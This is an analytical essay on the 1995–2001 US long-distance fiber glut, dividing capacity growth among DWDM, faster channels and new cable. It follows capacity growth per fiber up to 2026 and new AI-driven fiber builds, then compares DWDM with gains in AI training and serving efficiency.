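A typical long-distance route in 1995 had about 30 strands, or 15 pairs, with one channel of 2.5 gigabits per second on each:

15 pairs × 1 channel × 2.5 gigabits = 37.5 gigabits per second each way

Newman (2001), in *Fiber bandwidth glut*, described a route of 2000 with 120 strands and the best equipment:

60 pairs × 80 channels × 10 gigabits = 48,000 gigabits per second each way

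Capacity rose 1,280-fold, which is 4 × 80 × 4. One way to divide the credit is to count doublings. The total is 10.3 doublings, of which 6.3 came from the channels, two from the bit rate and two from the extra fiber. DWDM therefore accounts for 61% of the growth, and the other two factors for 19% each. (This is the same as comparing the logarithms of the three factors.)

With one channel per fiber, Newman's route could carry 600 gigabits per second instead of 48,000. Without DWDM, then, it would have kept just over 1% of its capacity, not the 39% that these percentages might suggest. With 15 pairs instead of 60, it could carry 12,000 gigabits per second, a loss of 75%. Because the factors multiply, removing just one of them eliminates most of the capacity.

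Newman was an executive at Altamar Networks, which sold optical switches, so he had a reason to emphasize the fiber's capacity. He also gives 57.6 terabits per second for what seems to be the same route, which would fit 144 strands, a cable size he mentions elsewhere. His date is about a year too early for 80 channels, so the table includes a case with 40. None of this changes the division much.

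| Comparison | Total rise | Channels | Bit rate | Fiber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One route, 1995 to Newman's 48 terabits | 1,280-fold | 61% | 19% | 19% |
| One route, 1995 to Newman's 57.6 terabits | 1,536-fold | 60% | 19% | 21% |
| One route, 1995 to 120 strands with 40 channels | 640-fold | 57% | 21% | 21% |
| All US long-distance fiber, end of 1995 to end of 2001 | 3,000-fold | 55% | 17% | 28% |

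The last row includes parallel networks, which a single-route calculation leaves out. KMI's Richard Mack told Laser Focus World that the United States had 170 million kilometers of fiber at the end of 2001, 23% of it in long-distance systems. The long-distance share is about 24 million fiber miles, more than nine times what the carriers in the FCC's survey owned at the end of 1995. The two counts may not cover exactly the same companies, and some of the old fiber could not have carried 80 channels without extra equipment, so the 3,000-fold rise is an upper estimate.

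Odlyzko's own figures give technology a larger share. He estimated that between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, fiber miles grew fivefold, DWDM raised the capacity of a fiber 100-fold, and demand grew about fourfold. New fiber would then account for 26% of the growth in potential capacity, and DWDM, including faster channels, for 74%. The fivefold figure agrees well with KMI's data, but 100-fold looks too high. Ciena's 40-gigabit system was already carrying live traffic in 1996, and a rise from 40 to 800 gigabits is only 20-fold. Odlyzko may have started from a typical fiber of 1997 rather than the best one. With a 20-fold rise, new fiber's share is 35%.

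### Fiber and channels without equipment

Most of this potential capacity never became usable. According to TeleGeography's figures in Laser Focus World, after the crash carriers were using 10% of their fibers and had equipped only 10% of the channels on those fibers. Multiplying the two gives 1% of potential capacity.

Other estimates of lit fiber are higher. Merrill Lynch put it at 35% in 2001, and the TIA cited 25% for the long-distance backbones in 2002. The consulting firm TeleChoice estimated that 80% of the country's fiber was dark, leaving 20% lit (Channel Futures, 2001). If carriers had equipped 10% of the channels in each case, the network had 1% to 3.5% of its potential capacity. TeleGeography's best-known number, 2.7%, falls in this range. Dreazen presents it as the share of installed fiber in use, but it makes more sense as a share of potential capacity.

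On TeleGeography's figures, dark strands and empty channels each multiplied the gap between potential and equipped capacity by ten, so they contributed about equally on a logarithmic scale. If 25% of the fiber was lit, dark strands multiplied the gap by four and empty channels still multiplied it by ten, which makes the channels' share about 62%. In both cases, DWDM accounts for at least half of the gap.

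Established carriers had lit most of their fiber before the boom, but Kraushaar lists only 5.5% of Qwest's fiber as lit at the end of 1996, when the company had just begun to build. A new network starts out mostly dark, so the lit share of the nation's fiber was bound to fall as companies like Qwest grew. The amount of lit fiber still rose. If the TIA's figure of 25% lit is right, carriers had lit about 6 million fiber miles by the end of 2001, twice as much as all the fiber they had owned five years earlier.

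The gap differed greatly from place to place. Laser Focus World gives TeleGeography's estimates for several markets:

| Market | Potential capacity (terabits per second) | Lit capacity (terabits per second) | Share lit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance links into Chicago | 1,800 | about 23 | 1.3% |
| Undersea, within Asia | 30.6 | 1.1 | 3.6% |
| Undersea, North to South America | 4.9 | 0.28 | 5.6% |
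| Undersea, across the Pacific | 7.0 | 1.3 | 19% |
| Undersea, across the Atlantic | 12.3 | 2.7 | 22% |

Undersea cables have less potential capacity because they can power only a limited number of amplifiers. Their owners also expect to light them slowly. Light Reading's *Huge amounts of cable capacity are unused, but that's business as usual* (2001) reports that only 11.6% of transatlantic capacity was in use that year. Long after the boom, Mauldin's *What's the Difference Between Lit Capacity and Potential Capacity?* (2017) found that the lit share had stayed below 25% on many undersea routes for the previous five years. The Atlantic's 22% in the table is therefore unremarkable, but ordinary planning would not easily explain Chicago's 1.3%.

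Some potential capacity was unlikely ever to be useful. Ed DeLong, who planned the network at the carrier Broadwing, told Hardy that he expected to move to another set of fibers before filling 80 channels on the first, because he thought a new technology would by then make the move worthwhile. An estimate that multiplies the number of strands by the capacity of the largest system on sale includes many channels that no carrier would have chosen to light, even with plenty of traffic.

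A route could also be short of capacity while most of its fiber was dark. eWeek's *Study Fiber Glut Running Out Fast* reports that TeleChoice found 63% of 22 major routes at or near capacity and a glut on only four. TeleChoice was selling the study to carriers and equipment makers, who would have welcomed the result. Still, the finding is compatible with the firm's estimate that 80% of fiber was dark, if the crowded routes lacked equipment rather than fiber. A carrier could add capacity to such a route by buying terminal equipment, without laying cable.

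### Switches and local links

Carriers also needed equipment to direct the traffic at each end of a route. Newman calculated that terminating 57.6 terabits per second with the standard equipment of the time would take 5,760 boxes, each filling a seven-foot rack. These would connect an office to only one other. Technicians had to join circuits by hand where network rings met.

The newest optical switches had 512 ports of 2.5 gigabits per second each, or about 1.3 terabits in total. It would take 38 of them to handle all 48 terabits of Newman's route. Newman expected electronic switch capacity to double every 18 months, more slowly than fiber capacity, and concluded that switching had replaced fiber as the scarce resource. His company was developing a switch that would fit 49,152 ports into 53 racks.

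He was right that switches made much of the fiber's potential capacity impractical to use. But carriers needed that many switches only if they had the traffic. At the end of 2000, all the Internet traffic in the country would have used, on average, less than a tenth of the capacity of one 512-port switch. Even with a generous allowance for traffic peaks and for packets that pass through several offices, a shortage of switches does not explain why so much fiber stayed dark.

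The local links between long-distance networks and their customers were a more plausible limit. Light Reading's *Metro fiber glut smaller than oversupply in long-haul transport* gives TeleGeography's estimate that the six most competitive American cities had 88 gigabits per second of bandwidth within their borders, half the long-distance bandwidth passing through them. The TIA found that carriers had lit between 45% and 75% of fiber within cities by the end of 2001. Few office buildings had a fiber connection, and most homes still used modems.

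Faster local links would have raised traffic, but probably not enough to fill the backbones. Odlyzko assumed that at most 60 million dial-up customers each used 100 megabytes a month and at most 15 million broadband customers each used 2,000. Together they would account for 36,000 of the 100,000 terabytes on the backbones each month. If all the dial-up customers had switched to broadband and used it as heavily as existing broadband customers, total traffic would have reached 214,000 terabytes a month, or about 640 gigabits per second, which is less than the capacity of one 80-channel fiber.

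Cheaper backbones could not lower customers' bills much. Odlyzko estimated that long-distance transport for all American Internet traffic cost about $2 billion a year at market prices, while businesses paid about $15 billion for their Internet connections. Most of the cost came from local links and equipment, which DWDM on long routes did little to reduce.

### Without DWDM, without new cable, or with the forecast traffic

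Whether DWDM caused the glut depends on what would have happened without it. The four years that Odlyzko studied, from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001, allow a rough test. His fourfold growth in demand follows from the 1997 mix of Internet traffic (10%, doubling each year), private lines (45%, growing by 40%) and voice (45%, growing by 10%):

(0.10 × 16) + (0.45 × 3.84) + (0.45 × 1.46) = 4.0

The growth rate for private lines is uncertain. Coffman and Odlyzko estimated it at only 15% to 20% a year in their 1999 study. At that rate, total demand would grow about threefold.

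The table compares this demand with potential capacity under different assumptions. In each range, the lower figure assumes that technology raised each fiber's capacity 20-fold, and the higher one uses Odlyzko's 100-fold. The cases without DWDM assume one channel per fiber throughout.

| Case | Growth in potential capacity | Growth in demand | Capacity growth ÷ demand growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 100- to 500-fold | 4-fold | 25 to 125 |
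| No DWDM, channels stay at 2.5 gigabits | 5-fold | 4-fold | 1.25 |
| No DWDM, channels reach 10 gigabits | 20-fold | 4-fold | 5 |
| DWDM, no new cable | 20- to 100-fold | 4-fold | 5 to 25 |
| Internet traffic doubles every four months | 100- to 500-fold | about 410-fold | 0.2 to 1.2 |
| Internet traffic doubles every 100 days | 100- to 500-fold | about 2,500-fold | 0.04 to 0.2 |

Without DWDM, and with channels still at 2.5 gigabits per second, new cable would have increased capacity only slightly faster than demand grew, so the network would have stayed about as full as before. At the end of 1996, AT&T and Sprint together reported 9.3 million DS-3 miles in use, about 22% of what their fiber could carry with one 2.5-gigabit channel per pair. The spare capacity would have been much like that of the 1980s. Even without DWDM, faster channels could have produced a fivefold excess, but carriers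 would have needed a regenerator for every channel at every site to use it.

DWDM would have created excess potential capacity even if no one had laid new cable after 1997. On average, the fiber already in place that year could have carried 2001's traffic with plenty to spare, provided carriers bought DWDM equipment and moved traffic off routes with unsuitable fiber. This supports the claim that DWDM was the larger cause of the excess potential capacity.

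If Internet traffic had doubled every four months, however, even Odlyzko's 500-fold rise in capacity would barely have kept up with demand. If it had doubled every 100 days, carriers would have faced a severe shortage, even with DWDM and the new cable. Odlyzko concluded that technology "successfully met the challenge posed by unrealistic business plans". Engineers had increased capacity by roughly as much as the traffic myth called for, but actual traffic grew more slowly.

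These cases hold everything else constant, but other things would have changed too. Without DWDM, carriers might have laid even more strands, or investors might have balked at the cost of lighting them. Traffic might also have grown more slowly. According to *off-topic*, a summary of engineers' recollections posted to a network operators' mailing list, a shortage of capacity contributed to the slowdown of 1997, because manufacturers of routers and optical equipment did not yet have the technology the networks needed.

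DWDM accounts for more of the excess capacity than of the wasted money. An empty channel cost a carrier little because the carrier had not yet bought its laser and receiver, whereas it had already paid for a dark cable's digging, rights of way and fiber. DWDM also reduced the value of dark cables, because a competitor with a single lit fiber pair could add channels and offer to carry a whole route's traffic. Bandwidth prices fell by an average of 65% a year in the two years before Dreazen's 2002 article.

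## Could the capacity of a fiber keep multiplying after 2001?

The best equipment of January 2001 could send 800 gigabits per second through one fiber in one direction. In 2026 the best could send about 80 terabits per second, a hundred times as much. Capacity kept multiplying, but it doubled about every four years, compared with every year or faster before. Almost all of the gain came from putting more bits into the same spectrum, and products are now close to the theoretical limit on how many bits that spectrum can carry.

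### More bits in the same spectrum

The systems of 2001 switched light on and off, so each pulse carried one bit. A 10-gigabit channel in a 50-gigahertz slot carried only 0.2 bits per second for each hertz of spectrum, a ratio engineers call spectral efficiency.

Dispersion made it hard to speed up this kind of signal. Standard fiber blurs a 10-gigabit signal after about 60 km and would blur a 100-gigabit signal after about 600 meters, so compensating fiber would have had to match the route's dispersion a hundred times as exactly. Light's two polarizations, which vibrate at right angles to each other, also travel at slightly different speeds if the fiber is not perfectly round. According to Heavy Reading's *Nearing the Shannon Limit* (2022), the two effects together made long-distance transmission at 100 gigabits impossible with receivers that only measured brightness.

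Coherent receivers, which carriers began to install around 2010, also measure the phase of the light, the position of the wave in its cycle. The receiver has its own laser, tuned to nearly the same frequency as the signal, and mixes the two beams. The mixture is bright when the waves are in step and dim when they are out of step. A second mixture, with the local laser's light delayed by a quarter of a cycle, shows whether the signal is ahead or behind. The receiver does this separately for each polarization, converts the results to numbers and passes them to a signal-processing chip. Dispersion shifts the phase of each frequency by a predictable amount, so the chip can calculate what the signal looked like before the fiber distorted it. The first coherent 100-gigabit systems reached more than 1,500 km, about as far as typical 10-gigabit ones.

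A transmitter can then use phase to carry data. With four possible phases, each symbol (the modern equivalent of a pulse) carries 2 bits in each polarization, or 4 in total. At 32 billion symbols per second, the signal carries 128 gigabits per second, of which about 100 are customers' data and most of the rest is error correction. It fits in the 50-gigahertz slot that used to carry 10 gigabits per second. Varying the brightness as well as the phase gives 16 or 64 possible symbols in each polarization, which carry 4 or 6 bits each.

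According to Alferness, commercial networks on land could carry about 10 terabits per second around 2013, using 100 channels of 100 gigabits per second each. Transoceanic cables carried about 4 terabits per second per fiber.

| Date | Equipment | Channels × bit rate | Terabits per second per fiber |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2001 | Lucent and Nortel | 80 × 10 gigabits | 0.8 |
| About 2013 | Commercial networks on land | 100 × 100 gigabits | 10 |
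| 2025 and 2026 | Nokia ICE6, one band | 53 × 800 gigabits | 42.4 |
| 2025 and 2026 | Nokia ICE6, two bands | about 100 × 800 gigabits | more than 80 |
| July 2026 | Ciena, compact modules | 64 × 800 gigabits | 51.2 |
| July 2026 | Ciena, high-performance equipment | 48 × 1.6 terabits | 76.8 |

The ICE6 figures come from Nokia Bell Labs' *ICE6 800Gb/s high performance coherent optics*, and Ciena's come from Xenos's *Optimizing Optical Architectures for Cloud and AI Networks* (2026). Both companies' totals are for fairly short routes. An ICE6 channel carries 800 gigabits per second for about 1,000 km, 600 for about 3,000 km and 400 for about 7,500 km. Ciena's example is a link of about 100 km, but IEEE ComSoc's *Lumen and Ciena Transmit 1.2 Tbps Wavelength Service Across 3,050 Kilometers* (2025) reports that Ciena and the carrier Lumen sent 1.2 terabits per second on one channel through 3,050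 km of Lumen's network.

Wider amplifier bands contributed little to the hundredfold rise, because the record systems of 2001 already used two bands. Lucent's system covered about 8 terahertz and carried 0.1 bits per second per hertz. Ciena's has 48 channels, each 200 gigahertz wide, which cover 9.6 terahertz and carry 8 bits per second per hertz. Spectral efficiency rose 80-fold, while the spectrum in use grew by only a fifth. But most carriers never equipped the second band. Gazettabyte's *How scaling optical networks is soon to change* finds that almost all growth in capacity since 2010 came within the usual erbium band, so many routes could still roughly double their capacity by adding the second band.

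### The power needed for another bit

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, showed in 1948 how much data a noisy channel can carry without errors. For light in one polarization, the limit is:

capacity = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power)

If the signal is 15 times as strong as the noise, the limit is 4 bits per second per hertz, since log₂ 16 is 4. A fifth bit requires a ratio of 31, and a sixth requires 63. Each further bit requires about twice as much power and adds a smaller percentage to the capacity. Ciena's best system carries 8 bits per second per hertz, or 4 in each polarization. Doubling that would require a ratio of at least 255, 17 times the minimum for 4 bits.

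A carrier could accept that cost if more power always helped. In glass, however, the distortion that strong light causes grows with the cube of the power. TU Berlin's *Coded Modulation for the Optical Fibre Channel* gives the resulting ratio as:

signal ÷ (noise + distortion) = P ÷ (A + ηP³)

Here P is the signal power, A is the noise from the amplifiers, and η measures how strongly the route distorts light. The ratio is highest when the distortion is half the amplifier noise. In the table, the amplifier noise is 1 unit and the highest ratio is 15.

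| Signal power | Distortion | Signal ÷ (noise + distortion) | Limit for both polarizations (bits per second per hertz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.25 (half the best level) | 0.06 | 10.6 | 7.1 |
| 22.5 (the best level) | 0.5 | 15 | 8.0 |
| 45 (double) | 4 | 9 | 6.6 |
| 90 (four times) | 32 | 2.7 | 3.8 |

Doubling the power beyond its best level therefore reduces how much the fiber can carry. Physicists had worked out this effect by about the time of the boom. *Nonlinear limits to the information capacity of optical fiber communications* calculated that a fiber with 50 terahertz of spectrum and a signal 100 times as strong as the noise could carry 330 terabits per second if glass did not distort light. It then showed that in real fiber the efficiency would level off and decline. Carriers were installing less than a terabit per second of capacity per fiber, so a limit in the hundreds of terabits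 hardly mattered to them. Bayvel, Maher and colleagues (2016), in *Maximizing the optical network capacity*, wrote that the steady advances had created "an illusion of infinite capacity".

### How much room is left

Gazettabyte's *How DSP smarts continue to improve optical transport* quotes Kim Roberts, who leads the design of Ciena's signal processing, as saying in 2023 that products were "within a couple of dB" of Shannon's limit. Omdia's *800G Technology*, which Ciena distributes, puts the gap at 1.5 decibels for the 800-gigabit generation. At 8 bits per second per hertz, closing a gap of 1.5 to 2 decibels would increase capacity by only 12% to 16%, which fits Roberts's remark that engineers were working on the next 10 to 20 percent. An earlier generation of Ciena's chips had gained 2.5 decibels in a single step.

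Ciena has an interest in presenting its products as nearly perfect, but its competitor Cisco describes the same situation. Malik (2025), in *Advancements and Applications of Coherent Pluggable Technology in High Bandwidth Transport Networks*, expects only incremental gains in spectral efficiency and says lower cost, power use and size now drive investment. The true limit is somewhat uncertain because fiber distorts signals. Roberts thinks products are still far from the theoretical bounds for such a fiber, but that the practical limit is what matters and "it's getting hard".

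Shannon's limit applies to each hertz of spectrum, so a channel can still get faster by taking up more spectrum. Verdict's description of the limit as a cap on the capacity of each wavelength is therefore misleading. Ciena's 1.6-terabit channel occupies the space of four 50-gigahertz slots, and Nokia plans to provide samples of a 2.4-terabit module from mid-2027, according to Cignal AI's *Nokia launches suite of optical solutions for AI era networks* (2026). Wider channels let a carrier buy fewer lasers and receivers, but fewer channels fit on each fiber. Carriers hardly faced this trade-off while most of the slots were empty.

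Using more spectrum offers a larger gain. *423.7 + 426.5 Tb/s GMI Bi-Directional HCF Transmission* (Yang, Aparecido and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments that sent 339 terabits per second through 100 km of ordinary fiber in 2024 and 450 terabits per second through installed fiber in 2026. The second experiment used 42.4 terahertz of spectrum, more than four times as much as Ciena's system. But erbium cannot amplify most of that range, so such systems also need amplifiers containing other elements, such as thulium and bismuth. They also use nearly all the wavelengths that glass transmits well.

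Lavery, Maher and colleagues (2015) estimate in *Why compensating fibre nonlinearity will never meet capacity demands* that the practical limit for standard fiber is about 1 petabit (1,000 terabits) per second, given the power that glass can handle and the limits of transmitters and receivers. That is about 12 times the highest capacity on sale, which leaves room for 3.6 more doublings, compared with the 8.3 doublings between 1995 and 2001.

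Around 2013, Alferness expected carriers to need petabit systems within eight to ten years. But he also expected traffic to grow about tenfold in a decade, which would have required 100 terabits per fiber, a tenth of a petabit. Manufacturers went on to build systems with roughly that capacity.

### More fibers, more cores and hollow fiber

By Shannon's formula, the same total signal power can carry more data when it is divided among several fibers. Suppose one fiber has a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 and carries 4 bits per second per hertz in each polarization. If its power were split equally between two fibers, each would have a ratio of 7.5 and carry 3.1 bits, for a total of 6.2, or 54% more data. Splitting power is especially useful in undersea cables, which have to bring electricity to every amplifier.

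Meta's newer transatlantic cables have more capacity only because they have more paths for light. *Inside Petal* (Rivera Hartling, Pecci and Mitchell, 2026) describes an increase from eight fiber pairs in Marea to 16 in Amitié and 24 in Anjana, which carries 500 terabits per second. Petal, due in 2029, will also have 24 pairs, but each fiber will contain two cores, the inner strands of glass that guide the light. It will carry 1 petabit per second over 7,000 km. By Meta's figures, Marea carries about 23 terabits per second per fiber pair and Anjana 21, while Petal will carry 21 per pair of cores.

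Extra fibers cannot share amplifiers as extra wavelengths do. *Optical Networks* (2024) notes that adding independent fibers multiplies the transceivers and amplifiers along with the capacity. Multicore fiber saves space in the cable, but Alferness thought it would be cheaper than parallel fibers only if one amplifier could serve several cores at once. Meta could have doubled Anjana's capacity with 48 ordinary fiber pairs or a second amplifier band, but it chose two-core fiber because power and equipment would not have to rise in proportion to capacity.

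On land, manufacturers are trying to shrink the equipment. Xenos, of Ciena, describes a network carrying 20 petabits per second that would need 22 huts if it used conventional amplifiers. Ciena's new design fits the amplifiers for 128 fiber pairs, instead of four, in one rack, so a single hut would be enough. The design saves buildings and electricity, though every fiber still needs amplification.

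Hollow-core fiber carries light almost entirely through air or another gas, in a core surrounded by thin glass tubes. The light distorts itself far less than in solid glass, so a carrier can use more power before the capacity starts to fall. Less light also scatters backward, which allows signals of the same wavelength to travel both ways through one fiber. Yang and colleagues used this property to send about 424 terabits per second in one direction and 427 in the other over 60 km, or 397 and 400 after error correction.

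Their fiber lost more than 0.2 decibels per kilometer, no better than ordinary fiber, but the best hollow fiber loses far less. *Hollow-Core Fiber for Long-Span Optical Frequency Transfer* (2026) cites a loss of 0.05 decibels per kilometer for a hollow fiber and a record low of 0.14 for solid glass. At 0.05 decibels per kilometer, light would lose as much power in 300 kilometers as it does in 75 kilometers of ordinary fiber.

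| Fiber | Terabits per second | Distance | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one core | 339 | 100 km | 2024 |
| 19 cores | 25,240 | 10 km | 2025 |
| Hollow core, both directions together | 850 | 60 km | 2026 |
| Hollow core | 21.7 | transoceanic, with 266 km between amplifiers | 2026 |

*Record-Breaking 1935.6 bit/s/Hz Spectral Efficiency in 19-Ring-Core Fiber Transmission* (2025) reports the 19-core result, which used seven patterns of light in each core. *Beyond Silica Assumptions* (2026) cites the transoceanic result. The largest capacities are still achieved over distances shorter than the gap between amplifiers on an ordinary route.

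Unlike DWDM, multicore and hollow-core fiber require a carrier to lay new cable, so they cannot add to excess capacity by suddenly multiplying what buried fiber can carry.

### New cables for AI data centers

The network company Zayo announced in April 2026 that it was building 8,000 route miles of long-distance fiber for AI traffic in the United States, with more than 15 million fiber miles. That is an average of about 1,900 strands along the routes, compared with 96 in Qwest's cables in the late 1990s and 432 in Metromedia's. All American long-distance networks together had about 24 million fiber miles at the end of 2001.

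With Ciena's 64-channel equipment on every pair, an average route in this project could carry about 48,000 terabits per second each way, a thousand times the 48 terabits of Newman's route from the boom. Better equipment multiplied the capacity of each pair by 64, and extra strands multiplied the route's capacity by almost 16. Measured in doublings, the extra strands account for 40% of the growth, about twice their share on a single route between 1995 and 2001.

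The buyers appear to need both capacity and new routes. About 5,000 of the 8,000 miles add to corridors where Zayo already has a network, such as Dallas to Atlanta, which suggests that capacity is the larger need. The other 3,000 miles are six new routes, including Denver to Chicago and Atlanta to Ashburn, Virginia. Data Center Frontier's *Zayo, NVIDIA Build the Long-Haul Backbone for Distributed AI* explains that developers increasingly choose data center sites for their available power as well as their fiber. Adding wavelengths to an old cable does little for a data center that the cable doesn't reach. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Zayo & Nvidia boost US fibre for AI infrastructure*, companies also need to connect groups of AI chips in different places. Xenos gives an example of such a connection with hundreds of fiber pairs, each carrying 51.2 terabits per second.

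Buyers differ in how much control they want over the fiber and equipment. *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic* (Casper, 2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia will have access to much of Zayo's new capacity as a customer, not an owner. Other buyers want to install their own equipment, which dark fiber allows. TelecomDrive's *Zayo Levels Up Its AI-Ready Infrastructure with New Routes* describes a 521-mile Zayo route from Chicago to Minneapolis that provides dark fiber with "ultra-high fiber counts". IEEE ComSoc's *Dell'Oro* reports that sales of amplifier systems that let large cloud companies choose and upgrade their transceivers separately rose by nearly 90% year over year in the third quarter of 2026.

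When a few large companies control capacity, everyone else can also run short. Blackman (2026) reports in *This is the crunch* that EXA Infrastructure plans a 500-terabit cable across the Atlantic because capacity there is running out much earlier than forecast. Large cloud companies are keeping their capacity for their own AI projects. EXA sells capacity, so it benefits from talk of a shortage, but it is also committing money to a new cable. Fiber is in short supply too. Blackman's *AT&T shores up $3bn fiber supplies with Corning* reports that AT&T agreed in September 2026 to buy more than $3 billion worth of fiber from the manufacturer Corning, though AT&T also needs fiber for its other networks.

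Zayo says it is not building speculatively, since it had a major customer before it announced the project. It will still have "significant available capacity" to sell on these routes, and its announcement does not give the customer's share. Its current projects together would add about 20 million fiber miles, as many as its network had in April. Zayo expects AI-related demand for bandwidth to grow two- to sixfold by 2030. If demand only doubles, the new strands could carry the increase on average, even if every old strand were already full and equipment did not improve.

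## Do efficiency gains multiply AI computing capacity as DWDM multiplied fiber capacity?

A carrier that installed DWDM added equipment along its existing fiber. Similarly, in AI computing, better software lets installed chips do more, and better chips let a data center do more with the same power supply.

| Fiber network | If the chip is the lasting asset | If the powered data center is the lasting asset |
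|---|---|---|
| Buried fiber | Installed chips | Building, grid connection and cooling |
| New terminal equipment | Better training methods, models and serving software | New chips |
| Laying another cable | Buying more chips | Building another data center |
| Dark fiber | Idle chips | Powered space without chips |
| Potential capacity | What the chips could do with the best known methods | What the site could do with the best chips on sale |

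Better software is the closer match to DWDM, provided the chips last long enough to benefit from it. In 1996, a typical Ciena system cost 2% to 6% as much as burying a cable over 600 km. New software costs even less to install because a company can copy it to every machine.

New chips are a much bigger purchase. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data center cost $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion went to Nvidia. An owner who replaces all the chips spends more than half of the original price again. The upgrade resembles DWDM only in that it reuses existing infrastructure, in this case the building and grid connection, which matters most where power is scarce.

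### What software can do for an installed chip

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the parameters until the model predicts text well. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running the finished model takes two. A company can save computation by training on better text, using a method that improves the model more with each token, or getting the same ability from fewer parameters.

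It can also run the finished model more efficiently. Suppose a model has 30 billion parameters stored in 16 bits each, or 60 gigabytes in total. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read 3.35 terabytes per second from it. To generate each token for a single user, the chip has to read the whole model, which takes 18 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes only 0.06 milliseconds. The chip would produce 56 tokens per second, and its arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time.

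Serving software reduces this waste by handling many users together. The chip reads each parameter once and applies it to all their conversations, so nearly 300 users could share each reading before arithmetic became the limit. But the conversations also need memory, and the model leaves only 20 gigabytes for them. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the reading time and leaves 50 gigabytes, enough for 2.5 times as many conversations. The H100 also does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast. But the parameters lose some precision, which may make some models less accurate.

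OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% in June 2025. It said the model was unchanged and attributed the cut to better software for running it. Competition may also have contributed, so the computation required could have fallen by less than 80%.

Older chips cannot use every improvement, just as dispersion-shifted fiber was poorly suited to DWDM. The H100 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, while its successor, the B200, does 4-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 8-bit. An H100 can still store parameters in 4 bits to save memory, but it has to convert them before calculating.

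### How fast training has become cheaper

The best-known recent estimate of algorithmic efficiency is a sixfold gain each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, derived it from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests. Few models had taken the same tests, so they first placed all the models and tests on one scale:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and α measures how sharply scores rise with ability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100% and equals 50% when ability equals difficulty. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 (August 2025) has an ability of 2.65.

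They then related ability to F, the number of operations used in training:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the training method and data. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Llama models, each of which Meta had trained in the same way at different sizes. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. So ln F can fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or 1.77, each year with no loss of ability. Since e^1.77 is about 6, the computation needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year.

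The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to a 50-fold gain each year. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a fourfold gain, while using Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold gain. Ho and colleagues found the 20-fold figure suspicious but had no strong reason to discard it. Tracking the models with the best methods, instead of the most capable models, raises the central estimate to ninefold.

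A more direct experiment found much slower progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of public training methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better text cut the computation needed for a given ability 12-fold, and better methods cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

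Earlier progress in image recognition was similar. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that efficiency doubled every 16 or 17 months (about 1.7-fold a year), depending on the level of performance.

Patel and Han's largest models used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the 10^26 that a leading model might use. Their experiment also left out private methods and the later stages of training. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many methods save little in small training runs and much more in large ones, so a small experiment can miss most of their value.

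This also makes it harder to use the sixfold estimate to measure what installed chips gain. In an example with invented numbers, Davidson describes a company that trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the new methods seem to cut the computation needed by a factor of 3.3. But if the company had used the new methods with only 10^25 operations, the old methods could have matched the result with 2.5 × 10^25, so the reduction at the old scale is a factor of 2.5.

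The smaller number is the right one to compare with DWDM, which added capacity to unchanged fiber. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to measure how savings depend on scale and assumed that savings are the same at every scale. Their estimate could therefore be too high for a company that keeps the same chips.

### Evidence from inside the laboratories

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in December 2026 that its training runs were smaller than outsiders had thought. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心, says that the company trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were the most capable at release. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms accounted for most of the growth in ability. A reader's reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the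 largest models could still have used more than 10^26 operations.

A training run of 10^26 operations is small for a large data center. If 100,000 H100 chips average 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, they can finish it in 29 days, or train about 12 such models a year. A large company that used its chips only for final training runs of this size would leave them idle for most of the year.

It has plenty of other work, including running models for customers. Kaplan still considers computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning all need it. (Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training rewards good results.)

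Finding better algorithms takes computation too. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × computation^0.45. Under that formula, a company that halved its research computation and kept the same researchers would make progress 27% more slowly. Part of the computation that better methods save therefore goes into finding the next ones, whereas carriers did not have to give up fiber capacity for experiments to get better DWDM equipment.

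Laboratories have also begun to publish their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss covers only the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

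*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzed OpenAI's data for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The data cover 13 models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast.

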